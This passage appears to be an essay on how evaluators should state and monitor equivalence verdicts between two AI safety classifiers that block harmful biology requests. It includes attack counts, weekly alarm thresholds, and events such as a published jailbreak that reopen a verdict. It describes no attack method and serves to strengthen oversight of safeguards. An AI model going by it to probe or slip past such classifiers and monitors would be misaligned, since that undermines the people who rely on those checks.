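"Equivalent" is too vague for a verdict. The evaluator should write down what the comparison showed, for whom, and for how long it holds. Here is an example for two classifiers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Classifier B lets through at most 2 percentage points more harmful biology requests than classifier A, for novices writing in English to the tested version of the model |
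| Yardstick | Share of harmful requests that get a useful answer |
| Evidence | 1,470 attacks on each; A failed 74 times and B 80 times, so B is at most 1.8 points worse with 95 percent confidence |
| Assumptions | Testers are at least as skilled as novices, and nobody publishes an easy way past B |
| Monitoring | 300 new attacks a week, with an alarm at 24 failures |
| Events that reopen it | An alarm, a published jailbreak, or a change to the model or classifier |
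| Expiry | Six months after testing |

Each assumption should have a matching event that reopens the verdict. If the verdict assumes that nobody publishes a way past the classifier, somebody has to watch for one. The alarm level should be based on how often it would be reached by chance. An alarm set at 24 failures a week will sound about once a year if B's failure rate stays near 5 percent, and in about nine weeks out of ten if the rate doubles to 10 percent. A rise to 7 percent would be much harder to detect, so weekly monitoring can't replace a new comparison when the verdict expires.

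The evaluator should be able to reopen a verdict without proof of harm. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA may revise a drug's equivalence rating if it finds documented problems or "significant potential" for them. The verdict should also specify what happens while the evaluator investigates, such as going back to classifier A. Otherwise, the developer has a reason to let the investigation drag on.

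Reopening a verdict is useful only if someone can still act on the new one. Nobody can recall a published census table or downloaded model weights, so letting a verdict expire after six months can prevent only later releases. The evaluator therefore has to judge the first release over the whole period in which it could do harm, which is 72 years for census answers, and should allow a smaller margin than for a safeguard the developer can replace.
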